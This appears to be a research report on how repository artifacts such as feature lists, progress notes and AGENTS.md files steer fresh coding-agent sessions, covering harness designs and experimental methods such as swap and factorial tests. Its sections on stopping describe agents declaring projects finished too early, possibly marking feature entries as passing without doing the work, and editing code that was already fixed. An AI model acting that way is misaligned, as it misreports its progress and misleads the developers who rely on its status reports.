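# Measuring how strongly repository artifacts steer a fresh coding agent's choices

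## How a fresh session picks up a coding project

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and test programs. Developers now give agents whole applications to build, which can take hours or days and is usually done over a series of sessions. A session is one run of the agent. A fresh session receives nothing from earlier sessions except what they stored in files and what the harness supplies. The harness is the software that starts each session and gives the model its prompts, tools and files. A repository is a project's folder together with its recorded history, and a repository artifact is anything that earlier work left there, such as code, notes, task lists, tests or saved versions.

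We need evidence to tell how far these artifacts determine the next session's actions and goals. The question only makes sense once it is clear how a session works.

### Context windows and statelessness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and the prompt gets longer with each one.

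This growth is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) it can handle in one call, input and output combined. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, distinguishes between windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. Source files and test logs fill even the larger window on a big enough project.

The model itself does not make up for this. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are set in training and do not change in ordinary use, so a finished session leaves no trace in them. Even within a session, Codex keeps track of its task through the conversation text, which its harness resends in full with every request. OpenAI's interface lets a request refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep every request self-contained and to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI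 to store their data.

When the context window fills, a harness can either compact the conversation or reset. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter version, and the same agent continues. A reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which picks up the unfinished work from a stored record; this transfer is called a handoff. Compaction keeps more continuity, while a reset gives the new agent a clean start, but the agent's work then depends on how good the record is.

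### The initializer and the coder

The best-known design for working across context resets comes from Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. The design was a response to failures Anthropic saw when it ran Opus 4.5, a strong coding model at the time, in a loop over many context windows. With only a prompt like "build a clone of claude.ai", the agent fell short of a production-quality application. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving the next session to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a session would sometimes look at the progress so far and declare the job finished.

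Anthropic's remedy gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. This first agent, the initializer, writes no features. It prepares the ground for the sessions that will:

- a feature list, which expands the user's short request into a long file of requirements (over 200 for the claude.ai clone), every one of them marked as failing;
- a progress note, `claude-progress.txt`, in which each session logs what it did;
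- a start-up script, `init.sh`, that gets the application running;
- a first commit, that is, a saved snapshot of the files in Git, the program that records the project's history.

An entry in the feature list has a category, a one-line description ("New chat button creates a fresh conversation"), a few steps for checking the feature, and a `passes` field set to `false`.

Every later session follows the same routine, which Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff members. The agent finds its working directory and reads the progress record. It then runs the start-up script and a quick test to make sure that it begins from a working state. It picks one feature that does not yet pass, builds it, and tests it in a real browser under automated control. If the test succeeds, the agent commits the code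 and marks the feature as passing. If unfinished features remain, the harness starts another session with an empty context window. The team wrote the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. This is a small piece of evidence that an artifact's form matters as well as its content, though the talk gives no figures.

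Osmani thinks, in *Long-running Agents*, that a developer can build a working version of this pattern in an evening from a shell script and a JSON file.

The artifacts in this routine serve different purposes. The start-up script saves the agent some work. The `passes` fields determine which features the agent might work on in the session. The feature list as a whole defines the intended product, so it is the closest thing in the repository to a goal.

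### What Anthropic changed in 2026

By March 2026, part of this machinery was no longer necessary. Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the original harness, tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit ("context anxiety"), and compaction alone did not fix the problem. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that Opus 4.5 showed much less of this behavior. The new harness therefore dropped resets and ran the build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

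It also divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator tested it as a user would and reported faults back. In the first version, the generator worked in sprints, one feature at a time, and negotiated with the evaluator before each sprint over what would count as done. The agents communicated through files, with one agent writing a file and another reading it and replying in the same file or a new one. The version using Opus 4.6 also dropped the sprints but kept the planner and evaluator.

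Anthropic told the planner to avoid technical detail, out of concern that a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built on it. Prabaker and Wilson recall the same problem with the older initializer, whose list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to implement mistaken design decisions. Both concerns depend on later agents following the file even where it is wrong. These are engineers' observations, not results from a controlled comparison.

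The Anthropic post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the record of past work outside the repository, in an append-only log of everything that happened. The harness can fetch any part of that log and give it to the model again. (Anthropic calls the log itself a "session", but this report uses the word differently.) Replayed events are explicit memory, a record of earlier sessions given directly to the agent. If an agent with such a log continues the work sensibly, the notes in the project folder may not have contributed.

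Fresh sessions will probably continue even after the end of resets, because each new Claude Code session still begins with an empty context window, and people close their laptops and come back the next day. Prabaker describes leaving work on a remote server and returning to it later, which is practical because a later model can search the files and reconstruct what happened.

### How each artifact reaches the model

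A file in a repository has no effect on a model until its text enters the context window. Usually, either the harness loads the file automatically or the agent opens it with a tool.

Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, take the first route. Developers use them to record build commands, coding conventions and standing rules. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and delivers it as a user message after the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads its AGENTS.md files once per run, before doing any work. Each file arrives in its own user-role message, according to the reference page *AGENTS.md*.

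Nearly everything else takes the second route. In Bolin's example, the model calls a tool to run `cat README.md`, and the file's contents come back labelled as tool output.

| Artifact | What it holds | Usual route to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Conventions, commands, standing rules | The harness loads it as a user message |
| Progress note | Work done, work remaining | The agent opens it; tool output |
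| Feature list | Functions to build, with their status | The agent opens it; tool output |
| Code and tests | The product so far, and its working habits | The agent opens, searches or runs them; tool output |
| Commits | Past changes, with messages | The agent asks Git for them; tool output |
| Start-up script | Commands that launch the application | The agent runs it and sees what it prints |

Claude Code also keeps notes outside the repository, which the agent writes about the user and the project. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. This memory feature is on by default in local sessions, so anyone studying the repository's influence alone has to switch it off.

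The harness determines how a file reaches the agent, so the same file can arrive by different routes. A progress note, for example, normally arrives as tool output. If a line in CLAUDE.md imports the note by giving its path after an @ sign, the harness loads the two files together, and the note arrives as part of a user message. Occasionally the text itself also differs by route. Claude Code strips certain hidden comments from CLAUDE.md when it loads the file, but the agent can see them if it opens the file with its reading tool.

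### The instruction hierarchy

The label on a text matters because developers train models to rank their inputs by it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trace this instruction hierarchy to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who put the system message first, the user's message second and tool output last, as untrusted input. OpenAI has since inserted a developer message between system and user. The rule has a compact form. Number the roles from the highest down, and write $\mathcal{C}_i$ for the responses that role $i$ permits. Start from everything the model could answer, $\mathcal{B}_0$, and go through the roles in turn. After role $i$ there remains

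$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the intersection is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each role may narrow what the roles above it left open. If its demands would leave nothing, the model ignores them.

Suppose a user asks for an export button, but the project's progress note reads "next: rewrite the login page, touch nothing else". The two instructions conflict, and the user's request takes precedence under the hierarchy. But the coding sessions in Anthropic's harness get a much vaguer request, to make incremental progress. Rewriting the login page is compatible with that, so the note's restriction still applies. The hierarchy matters only when instructions conflict, and few do when an agent is simply told to carry on with a project.

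OpenAI's first Model Spec, its 2024 rulebook for model behaviour, looks stricter. In the passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, instructions inside tool outputs and attached files count by default as information, not as instructions. This may make little practical difference for a progress note, because information about what remains to be done is enough to steer an agent instructed to do what remains. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes a message's data component, which the model processes without acting on it, from its instruction component, the behaviour it calls for. The surrounding context determines how much of each there is. In the paper's example, the same email is plain data in one conversation and implies a directive in another.

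The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the role labels, so models learn fewer than five ranks. A feature list approved by the project's owner and a mistaken note from an earlier session get the same rank if the agent opens both with the same tool.

Models do not always follow the ranking. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. These rates do not transfer to repositories, because many of the benchmarks test the model against deliberate attacks, and an out-of-date progress note is not an attack. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether the route decides conflicts between project files that involve no attack.

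### If the files were different

Repository artifacts might change both the next session's individual choices and the goal that its behaviour serves over many such choices. Choices such as which feature the agent takes up, where it saves a file, and which naming convention it follows are fairly easy to observe. The goal is much harder to identify. Most published experiments measure the small choices, but a file can reliably move an agent from one naming convention to another without giving it a new goal.

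The files' effect on the agent's choices is separate from their effect on its success. For example, a convention file can alter hundreds of decisions with no effect on whether the program works, while a start-up script can save an hour without changing any decisions.

Anthropic's own comparisons are mostly about whether the agent succeeds. In one of them, Opus 4.5 received a one-sentence request for a retro video game maker, once working alone and once inside the three-agent harness. The solo version looked plausible, but the game did not respond to input. The harness version was playable, at more than twenty times the cost. It also had a built-in AI assistant for generating parts of the game. The request had not mentioned an assistant, but the planner, which Anthropic had instructed to look for uses of AI, included one in its specification. The specification appears to have set the aims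 of the agent that read it, but this comparison can't isolate its effect, because there was only one run of each setup and the two differed in the planner, the evaluator and the budget. A later trial comes closer, because Anthropic was by then removing one component at a time. Without the planner, the generator started building with no specification and produced an application with fewer features. Anthropic gives no counts for this.

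Continuity between sessions may also come from the model rather than the repository. Every session of a project normally runs on the same weights, so the sessions share the same habits. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude tends towards safe, predictable page layouts when given no direction. Ten sessions in a row could produce such layouts and appear to follow a common plan even if the repository contained none. An agent's default choice is the one it makes when no artifact bears on the decision. If an artifact recommends that default, the agent will seem to have obeyed it whether or not the artifact had any influence. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the file, leave everything else alone, and see whether the next session's choice changes too.

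## How to measure the pull of one artifact

Changing a file once and watching one session gives only weak evidence of the file's influence, because an agent can choose differently in two sessions that start from identical files. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development agents, two set-ups were the same until after the first attempt at each task, and both ran the model at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. An experiment therefore has to estimate how often the agent makes each possible choice with a given version of the artifact.

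### Two formulas

Let $A$ be the artifact, $a$ one version of it, and $Y$ the agent's choice. Let $c$ stand for everything the experimenter holds fixed, which means the model, the prompt, the harness and all the other files. The quantity to estimate is

$$p_a(y) = P\big(Y = y \mid do(A = a),\, c\big).$$

Judea Pearl's $do$ notation means that the experimenter put version $a$ in place rather than finding it there. The experimenter copies the project many times, puts version $a$ into each copy, starts one fresh session per copy and counts the choices. Sessions that get the same version form one arm of the experiment.

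Now take a second version, $b$, that points to a rival choice. The swap effect on choice $y$ is

$$\Delta(y) = p_a(y) - p_b(y),$$

where $a$ is the version that points to $y$. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference to how often the agent chooses $y$, and 1 if the agent always chooses $y$ with version $a$ and never with version $b$. The total variation distance compares the two distributions as a whole:

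$$TV(p_a, p_b) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \big| p_a(y) - p_b(y) \big|.$$

This measure runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and registers changes even in choices that neither version mentions. However, it comes out too high in small samples, as Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention*. Every chance difference between the arms adds to the sum, and none can cancel another.

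Both formulas compare chances, which suits agents because they behave partly at random. An agent would rarely be certain to choose differently without the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives David Lewis's definition for such cases: one event depends causally on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its tool changes one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there many times, and records the distribution of outcomes. With an edited file, the change comes before the agent's first step, so the effect includes everything the agent does differently after reading the file.

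### Why the experimenter has to set the file

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred real projects and finds that new sessions nearly always begin with the feature named in the progress note. This would be weak evidence that the note influenced them. For example, if an earlier session wrote the note after looking at half-finished export code, a new session running on the same model can see that code too, and might well have picked export without the note. The code and the model's habits produce both the note and the choice, so the two would match even if no agent ever opened the note.

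Random assignment breaks this link. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) states formally that if something sets a variable independently of its usual causes, the resulting frequencies are causal and need no statistical correction. A coin flip between two versions of a list meets this condition. A script can do the assignment instead of a person, since an intervention need only be a suitably external causal process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

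Even in a randomized experiment, an edit can change more than the experimenter intended. Lin and colleagues studied language models that simulate human users in experiments, and found that the treatment can change which person the model simulates. In their illustration, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, so that coach and one who avoids technical language would be tested on different clients. Similarly, a list in a repository that opens with export might suggest an accounting product, while one that opens with search might suggest a document archive, and the agent might then write all its code a little differently.

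Lin and colleagues check for this with negative control outcomes, which are outcomes the treatment should not affect. For a reordered feature list, one such outcome is the agent's naming style. If naming style changes when the list is reordered, the edit has changed more than the agent's priorities. The measured effect of the file is still real, but the experimenter can't attribute it to the order of the entries.

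### An invented example

The following experiment is hypothetical, and its numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. A half-built application still lacks data export and search. The experiment has three arms of 40 runs each, and every run is a fresh session with the prompt "Continue the project". The first arm has list A, which puts export first, the second has list B, which puts search first, and the third has no list.

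| First feature the agent works on | List A (export first) | List B (search first) | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 34 | 9 | 22 |
| Search | 4 | 29 | 12 |
| Something else | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With list A, 34 of 40 sessions start with export (0.85), and with list B, 9 of 40 do (0.225). The swap effect on export is 0.85 − 0.225 = 0.625, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.80. The total variation distance between the two lists is also 0.625, because the "something else" row is the same in both.

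An experimenter who compared list A only with no list would report 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, less than half as much. The agent already chose export in 55% of runs without a list, so list A could add at most 0.45, and it added two thirds of that. List B worked against the default and raised search from 0.30 to 0.725. The swap test avoids this problem, which gets worse as the default gets stronger. If the agent had chosen export in 39 of 40 runs without a list, even a list it always followed would have raised that share by only 0.025.

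The total variation distance is biased upward. If two arms of 40 runs both had the no-list distribution, the measured distance between them would still average about 0.12 by chance. A second arm with identical files gives the experimenter a baseline for comparison.

### Levels of outcome

The example measures one thing, the first feature the agent takes up. A file could also act on smaller or larger matters.

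| Level | What to record | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Path taken | Files opened, commands run | Whether the agent looks for code in the folder the list names |
| Way of implementing | Structure and style of the new code | Whether export reuses an existing helper function |
| Next task | First feature worked on | Export or search |
| Order of tasks | Sequence over the whole session | Export, search, then the login page |
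| Decision to stop | When the agent declares the work finished | After one feature, or when every entry passes |
| Stated goal | What the agent writes that it is trying to achieve | "Complete the list" or "make the app useful to accountants" |

An artifact can have a strong effect in one row without having one in the next. For example, an agent may open the folder that the list names but build the feature in its own way. It may also start with export because the list does, then choose the order of the remaining features based on the code.

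An effect can also fade within a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function with a certain comment and checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session, though much of the drop came in the first three or four functions. A test that checks only the first choice in a session would miss this decline.

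These levels also don't predict whether the program works. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three real repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. One of these files included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. On that project, Claude ran the whole suite 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, though this result is suggestive at best because Khatri found it after the fact in a handful of tasks. Across all three projects, Claude's success rate was 53.3% without the files and 55.6% with them, a difference well within the noise. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports the same pattern for a broader set of behaviours. With an instruction file present, agents ran more tests and searched more files, but solved about as many tasks as without one.

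The same split appears when the artifact is the code itself. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code 33 tasks in pairs of repositories that behaved alike, one with tidy code and one with messy code. Across 660 runs, the pass rate did not change, but in the tidy versions the agent returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The last row of the table needs the most caution, because an agent's written reasons may have little to do with its actions. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the first step in the written reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o and let it continue. In 30 audited cases, the final answer stayed essentially the same 77% of the time. The model is old, the audit was small, and the model already knew the answers to many of the questions, so it is unsurprising that it returned to them. Still, when an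 agent writes "my goal is to finish the export feature", its behaviour needs to be measured separately.

The table has no row for the goal an agent actually pursues, because no single choice reveals it. That goal should be inferred from several choices, including some that the artifact does not mention. Testing whether the goal lasts requires chains of sessions.

### Removing, reversing and rewording the file

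A three-arm test runs the same task with an artifact correct, altered and removed, then compares the results. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used this test across 732 runs with corrected, outdated and deleted instructions. Altering and removing an artifact both take away the correct information, but they affect the model differently. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which applies a similar scheme to models that process images, explains that a model without help carries on as it naturally would, while a model given a false input works from a false premise. If the artifact is a feature list, removing it shows what the agent chooses by default, and altering it shows whether the agent will follow the list instead of that default.

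Removing an artifact is also harder than it looks. Deleting a feature list also deletes its descriptions and test steps, not just its priorities. The agent can still recover the file from Git if an earlier commit contains it, or find its main points quoted in a note. Khatri took AGENTS.md out of the project folder in every arm, so that the text could reach the agent only by the route under test, and cut later commits from the history because they contained the solutions. Testing the deletion of a feature list requires removing the list from earlier commits too.

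A swap should work in both directions. In the invented example, list A raises export above its default and list B raises search above its own. If only list A had worked, any list might nudge this agent towards export, perhaps because export is the easier item to tick off. *SkillSeam* (2026) relied on this symmetry in a test where two instruction packages were each described as responsible for the same job. The agent reported a conflict in seven of eight sessions when the job was currency conversion, and in seven of eight when it was report export. An effect of reading order would probably have favoured one of them. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a two-direction design for code patterns, varying in turn the files nearest to the task and those of a related part of the project.

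The direction of editing also matters when preparing the repositories. Trivedi and Schmitt made three of their six pairs by having agents degrade clean code and three by having agents clean up messy code. If they had used only the first method, the messy repository in every pair would also have been the machine-edited one, and they could not have separated the effect of messiness from the effect of machine editing.

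A placebo edit checks whether the agent is reacting to a change in the text rather than to what the text says. For list A, the edit could reword every entry but keep the order. If 33 or 35 of 40 sessions still start with export, the wording hardly matters. If only 24 do, much of the swap effect of 0.625 may come from phrasing.

How badly an experiment can mislead without this control is clear from a robotics study, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*. They wanted to know whether robot-control models use the facts in their stored memories. In one arm, they replaced a memory with one that held a different fact, and in another with one that held the same fact. Writing $\rho_T$ and $\rho_S$ for the shares of trials whose result flipped, the part of the effect that is specific to the fact is

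$$\theta = \rho_T - \rho_S.$$

In a robot colour-memory task, repeating 388 trials exactly flipped none of the results. Making the smallest possible change to the stored numbers flipped 11.9%, a figure that includes any effect of the procedure for installing the change. Replacing the stored fact with a different one had no clear effect beyond that of replacing it with the same fact. Tampering with the memory changed what the robot did, but there was no evidence that the robot used the fact.

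An experimenter can also build a control that keeps the artifact's form but removes its message. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, did this with error reports. The placebo had the same template and number of bullet points as the real report, and only the relevant facts differed. The equivalent for a feature list would be a file of the same length and layout that gives no feature priority.

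### Checking whether the agent read the file

The transcript usually shows whether the agent opened files that the harness does not load, such as feature lists and progress notes, if there is a strict rule for what counts as opening a file. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), which tests instruction files for medical agents, counts a successful read or an automatic load, but not a directory listing, a mention of the path or a failed attempt. It scores opening the file separately from getting the task right.

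This gives two possible effects to report. Suppose, still in the invented example, that 32 of the 40 sessions opened the list in each arm, and that 4 of the 8 others started with export either way. Among readers, 30 of 32 then chose export with list A and 5 of 32 with list B, a swap effect of 0.78. Over all runs it remains 0.625. If the list has no effect on sessions that don't open it, the two are linked by the share of readers $r$:

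$$\Delta_{\text{readers}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{all}}}{r} = \frac{0.625}{0.8} \approx 0.78.$$

The figure over all runs measures the practical effect of having the file in the folder. The figure over only the runs in which the agent read the file is closer to a measure of how strongly the text influences the model once it is in the context window.

Comparing sessions that read list A with sessions that read list B is fair as long as the contents don't affect which sessions open the file. This holds when the agent decides to open the file before it knows what is inside, but not when, for instance, a keyword search finds only one version. Comparing sessions that read the list with sessions that didn't is never safe, because those that read it may be more thorough and might have chosen differently even without it.

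The agent may also read only part of the changed material. Luo and colleagues report that in the colour task, every lookup returned a replaced memory in between 70% and 83% of trials. They therefore describe their result as the effect of the swaps "as delivered".

### How many runs, and in what order

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. Success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same set-up, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences led to different approaches to the problem.

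Those are averages over 500 tasks, and one choice in one project is far noisier. With 10 runs per arm instead of 40, the same proportions as in the invented example would give an interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.97, which is enough to show that the list matters but says little about how much. Detecting a swap effect of 0.10 around an even split takes nearly 400 runs per arm for an 80% chance of success, and halving the effect quadruples that number. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that follows the same rule, with about 9 runs of the benchmark needed to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

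More runs in a single project make that project's result more precise but don't show whether it holds elsewhere. Khatri argues that studies of this kind need more tasks and that extra repeats barely help. The claim about repeats seems too strong, since in Khatri's own simulation, going from 3 to 10 repeats raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. But detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. For repository artifacts, a sensible experiment would repeat the swap in many projects with different pairs of features and report the effect for each project. Otherwise, a list that attracts the agent in half the projects and repels it in the other half would average out to no effect.

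The order of runs matters because the model behind a commercial service can change without notice. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports this limitation in its own comparison. Some of its arms ran at least a day apart, the provider gave no fixed model version, and matching the runs by task could not correct for a change that affected a whole period. The remedy is to run the arms in blocks, each containing one run of every arm, close together in time and in shuffled order. If the provider then updates the model halfway through the experiment, the update affects all arms about equally.

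A small difference supports the conclusion that a file has no influence only if the interval around that difference lies wholly inside a margin fixed in advance. Luo and colleagues set this margin at 7.5 percentage points for the colour task. Khatri's data limit the effect of instruction files on success to less than 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, so effects large enough to matter to a developer remain possible. Most of Khatri's tasks were also so easy or so hard that the agent passed or failed every time, whatever it had read, so they could not show an effect on success. Similarly, if the agent already makes a choice by default in every session, comparing the file with no file cannot show whether the file also pulls the agent toward that choice.

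### When several artifacts carry the same information

In a real project, the progress note, the feature list, the last commit message and a half-written export module may all suggest that export is the next task. Deleting the feature list then barely changes the agent's choice, because the other artifacts still suggest export.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with two assassins who aim at a dictator. The second holds fire when he sees the first one shoot. The first assassin caused the death, although the dictator would have died without her. Similarly, when a session reads the progress note and starts on export without opening the list, the note caused that choice, although without it the session would have opened the list and started on export anyway.

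*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each piece of context $C_i$ by how much information it gives about the output $T$ once all the other pieces, $C_{\setminus i}$, are known, written $I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i})$. If two pieces are exact duplicates, each scores zero. These scores correctly measure what each piece adds to the rest, but they don't mean that neither piece matters.

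A factorial design, which tests combinations of artifacts, avoids this problem. Here the invented project has a progress note that names export as the next step, and each cell again has 40 runs. Each entry is the number of sessions that start with export.

| | No note | Note naming export |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 22 (0.55) | 34 (0.85) |
| List A | 34 (0.85) | 35 (0.875) |

Deleting only the list from the complete project lowers export from 0.875 to 0.85, which an experimenter would report as no effect. Deleting only the note gives the same result. Deleting both lowers export to 0.55, a drop of 0.325. Redundancy shows up in the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Here the interaction is 0.875 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.55 = −0.275. A clearly negative value means the artifacts can substitute for one another.

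When each artifact needs a single number, Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what an artifact adds over every order in which the artifacts could be added. The list adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.025 if it comes second, so its share is 0.1625. The note's share is the same, and together they make up the full 0.325. Shah tried the method on a simulated agent that failed only if two steps both went wrong. Testing one step at a time overstated the total, while the Shapley estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 added up to nearly the true 0.91. With redundant files, testing one at a time understates the total instead.

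Redundancy also affects swap tests, but in a different way. If the experimenter installs list B while the note still names export, the two files conflict, and the result shows which one the agent follows. That is useful, but it doesn't measure how strongly the written record as a whole steers the session. To measure that, the experimenter has to swap every artifact together, so that one version of the project points to export throughout and the other to search.

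Factorial designs grow quickly. Four artifacts with two versions each make 16 combinations, or 640 sessions at 40 per combination. McMillan varied the size of the instruction file, the position of the instruction, the number of files and the presence of a contradiction. Testing every combination would have required 120 conditions. McMillan ran 24, which covered each factor and three of the six possible pairs, and found no detectable effect on compliance from any of them. The required comment also never appeared in 1,669 functions written without instruction files, so any appearance had to come from the file. Few decisions about what to build next have a baseline of zero. Leaving out combinations is reasonable when the factors probably act separately, but not when the artifacts may duplicate one another, because the interaction is then the main effect of interest.

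An artifact can add influence even when other artifacts already agree with it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied an unusual response format in 8 of 15 sessions when only the files nearest to the task used it, and in all 15 when a related part of the project used it as well. When the related files used the format and the nearest ones did not, no session copied it. If the related files had been tested only in opposition to the nearest ones, they would have seemed to have no influence.

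## Feature lists, plans and the choice of the next task

A fresh session's choice of task is the closest thing to a goal that an experimenter can observe in a single choice. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a swap test on a feature list, or a test that marks unbuilt features as finished. The available evidence comes from experiments on plans inside an agent's prompt and on when agents stop, and from reports on long projects in which nobody varied the list.

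### Reordering a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a swapped list. They collected 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness for fixing reported bugs, using four models and eight versions of a plan. The standard plan has four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. One version put the patch before the reproduction test. Others dropped a step, added a step, or repeated the plan every five turns. One set of runs had no plan.

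To score whether an agent kept to the order, Liu and colleagues note when each of the plan's $m$ steps first occurs in the run. They list these positions in the plan's order, $i_1, \dots, i_m$, and find the longest increasing subsequence (LIS):

$$\text{order compliance} = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}$$

An agent that ignores the reordering and reproduces the bug before patching gets the positions 1, 3, 2, 4. The longest increasing subsequence has three of the four members, so the score is 0.75. Devstral-small, a coding model, averaged 0.75 under the reordered plan on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the rest. When given the standard plan, repeated every five turns, it averaged 0.99 and 0.97. These scores are about what one would expect if it had kept its usual order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as the reordered plan required, but it also tended to do so with no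 plan.

The plans still had some effect. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out that step than when they had no plan, though they did not stop entirely.

It is unclear how far this applies to feature lists. The plan was in the system prompt, which takes priority over a project file, and it described how to fix a bug that someone had already assigned. Models have probably had a lot of training on the order of debugging steps and much less on whether to build export or search first. They might therefore follow a feature list more readily than they followed this plan, even though the list has lower priority.

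### Deciding that the work is finished

A session also chooses when to stop. In the claude.ai project, Anthropic saw sessions try to build everything at once, even with compaction, and the next session then spent much of its time getting the basic application to run again. The code itself seems to have led sessions to claim too early that the job was done, since they apparently took existing features as a sign that the project was complete.

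The feature list was meant to fix both problems. An agent that sees 200 entries marked as failing has little reason to conclude that the work is finished. But Anthropic introduced the list alongside progress notes and a prompt asking for incremental work, so any improvement could come from the combination. Some early stopping also depended on the model, since "context anxiety" faded in newer versions. Anthropic's observations are informal, and they differ on when this happened. Context anxiety was largely gone in Opus 4.5 according to Anthropic's written account, but disappeared only in Opus 4.6 according to a talk by its engineers Prabaker and Wilson.

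The list is useful only if sessions leave its entries intact. Anthropic preferred JSON because its models overwrote it less often, but a session can still delete entries or mark them as passing too early. An experimenter should therefore save the list before and after every session. Otherwise, a session that finished the work and one that only edited the list can look the same in the final count.

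Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of stopping in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from Python projects, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. For two of the models, the researchers also varied the repository and the prompt. They ran another 150 tasks in which a weaker model's faulty fix replaced the correct one.

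| Share of runs in which the agent left the code alone | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix in place | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Correct fix, plus a test that confirms it | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Correct fix, but no Git history and no ready-made test environment | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Correct fix, and a prompt that allows for making no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Faulty fix in place | 70.7% | 77.3% |

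The faulty fix is the most relevant case for repository artifacts. Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of those tasks with the faulty patch in the code and 27.3% of the same tasks without it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 5.3% and 24.4%. Part of the drop may come from patches that made the bug harder to repair, but in most runs the agents changed no code. They seem to have stopped looking for a solution because the earlier work looked like one, much as in Anthropic's anecdote. The agents were also no more likely to leave a correct fix alone than a faulty one, although the two rows cover different sets of tasks.

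The prompt mattered at least as much as the repository. When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the existing fix in 79.5% of runs and left the code alone in 65.5%. When the prompt added that it could then stop without changing the code, these shares rose to 81.0% and 80.5%. Without that addition, the agent recognised in many runs that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway.

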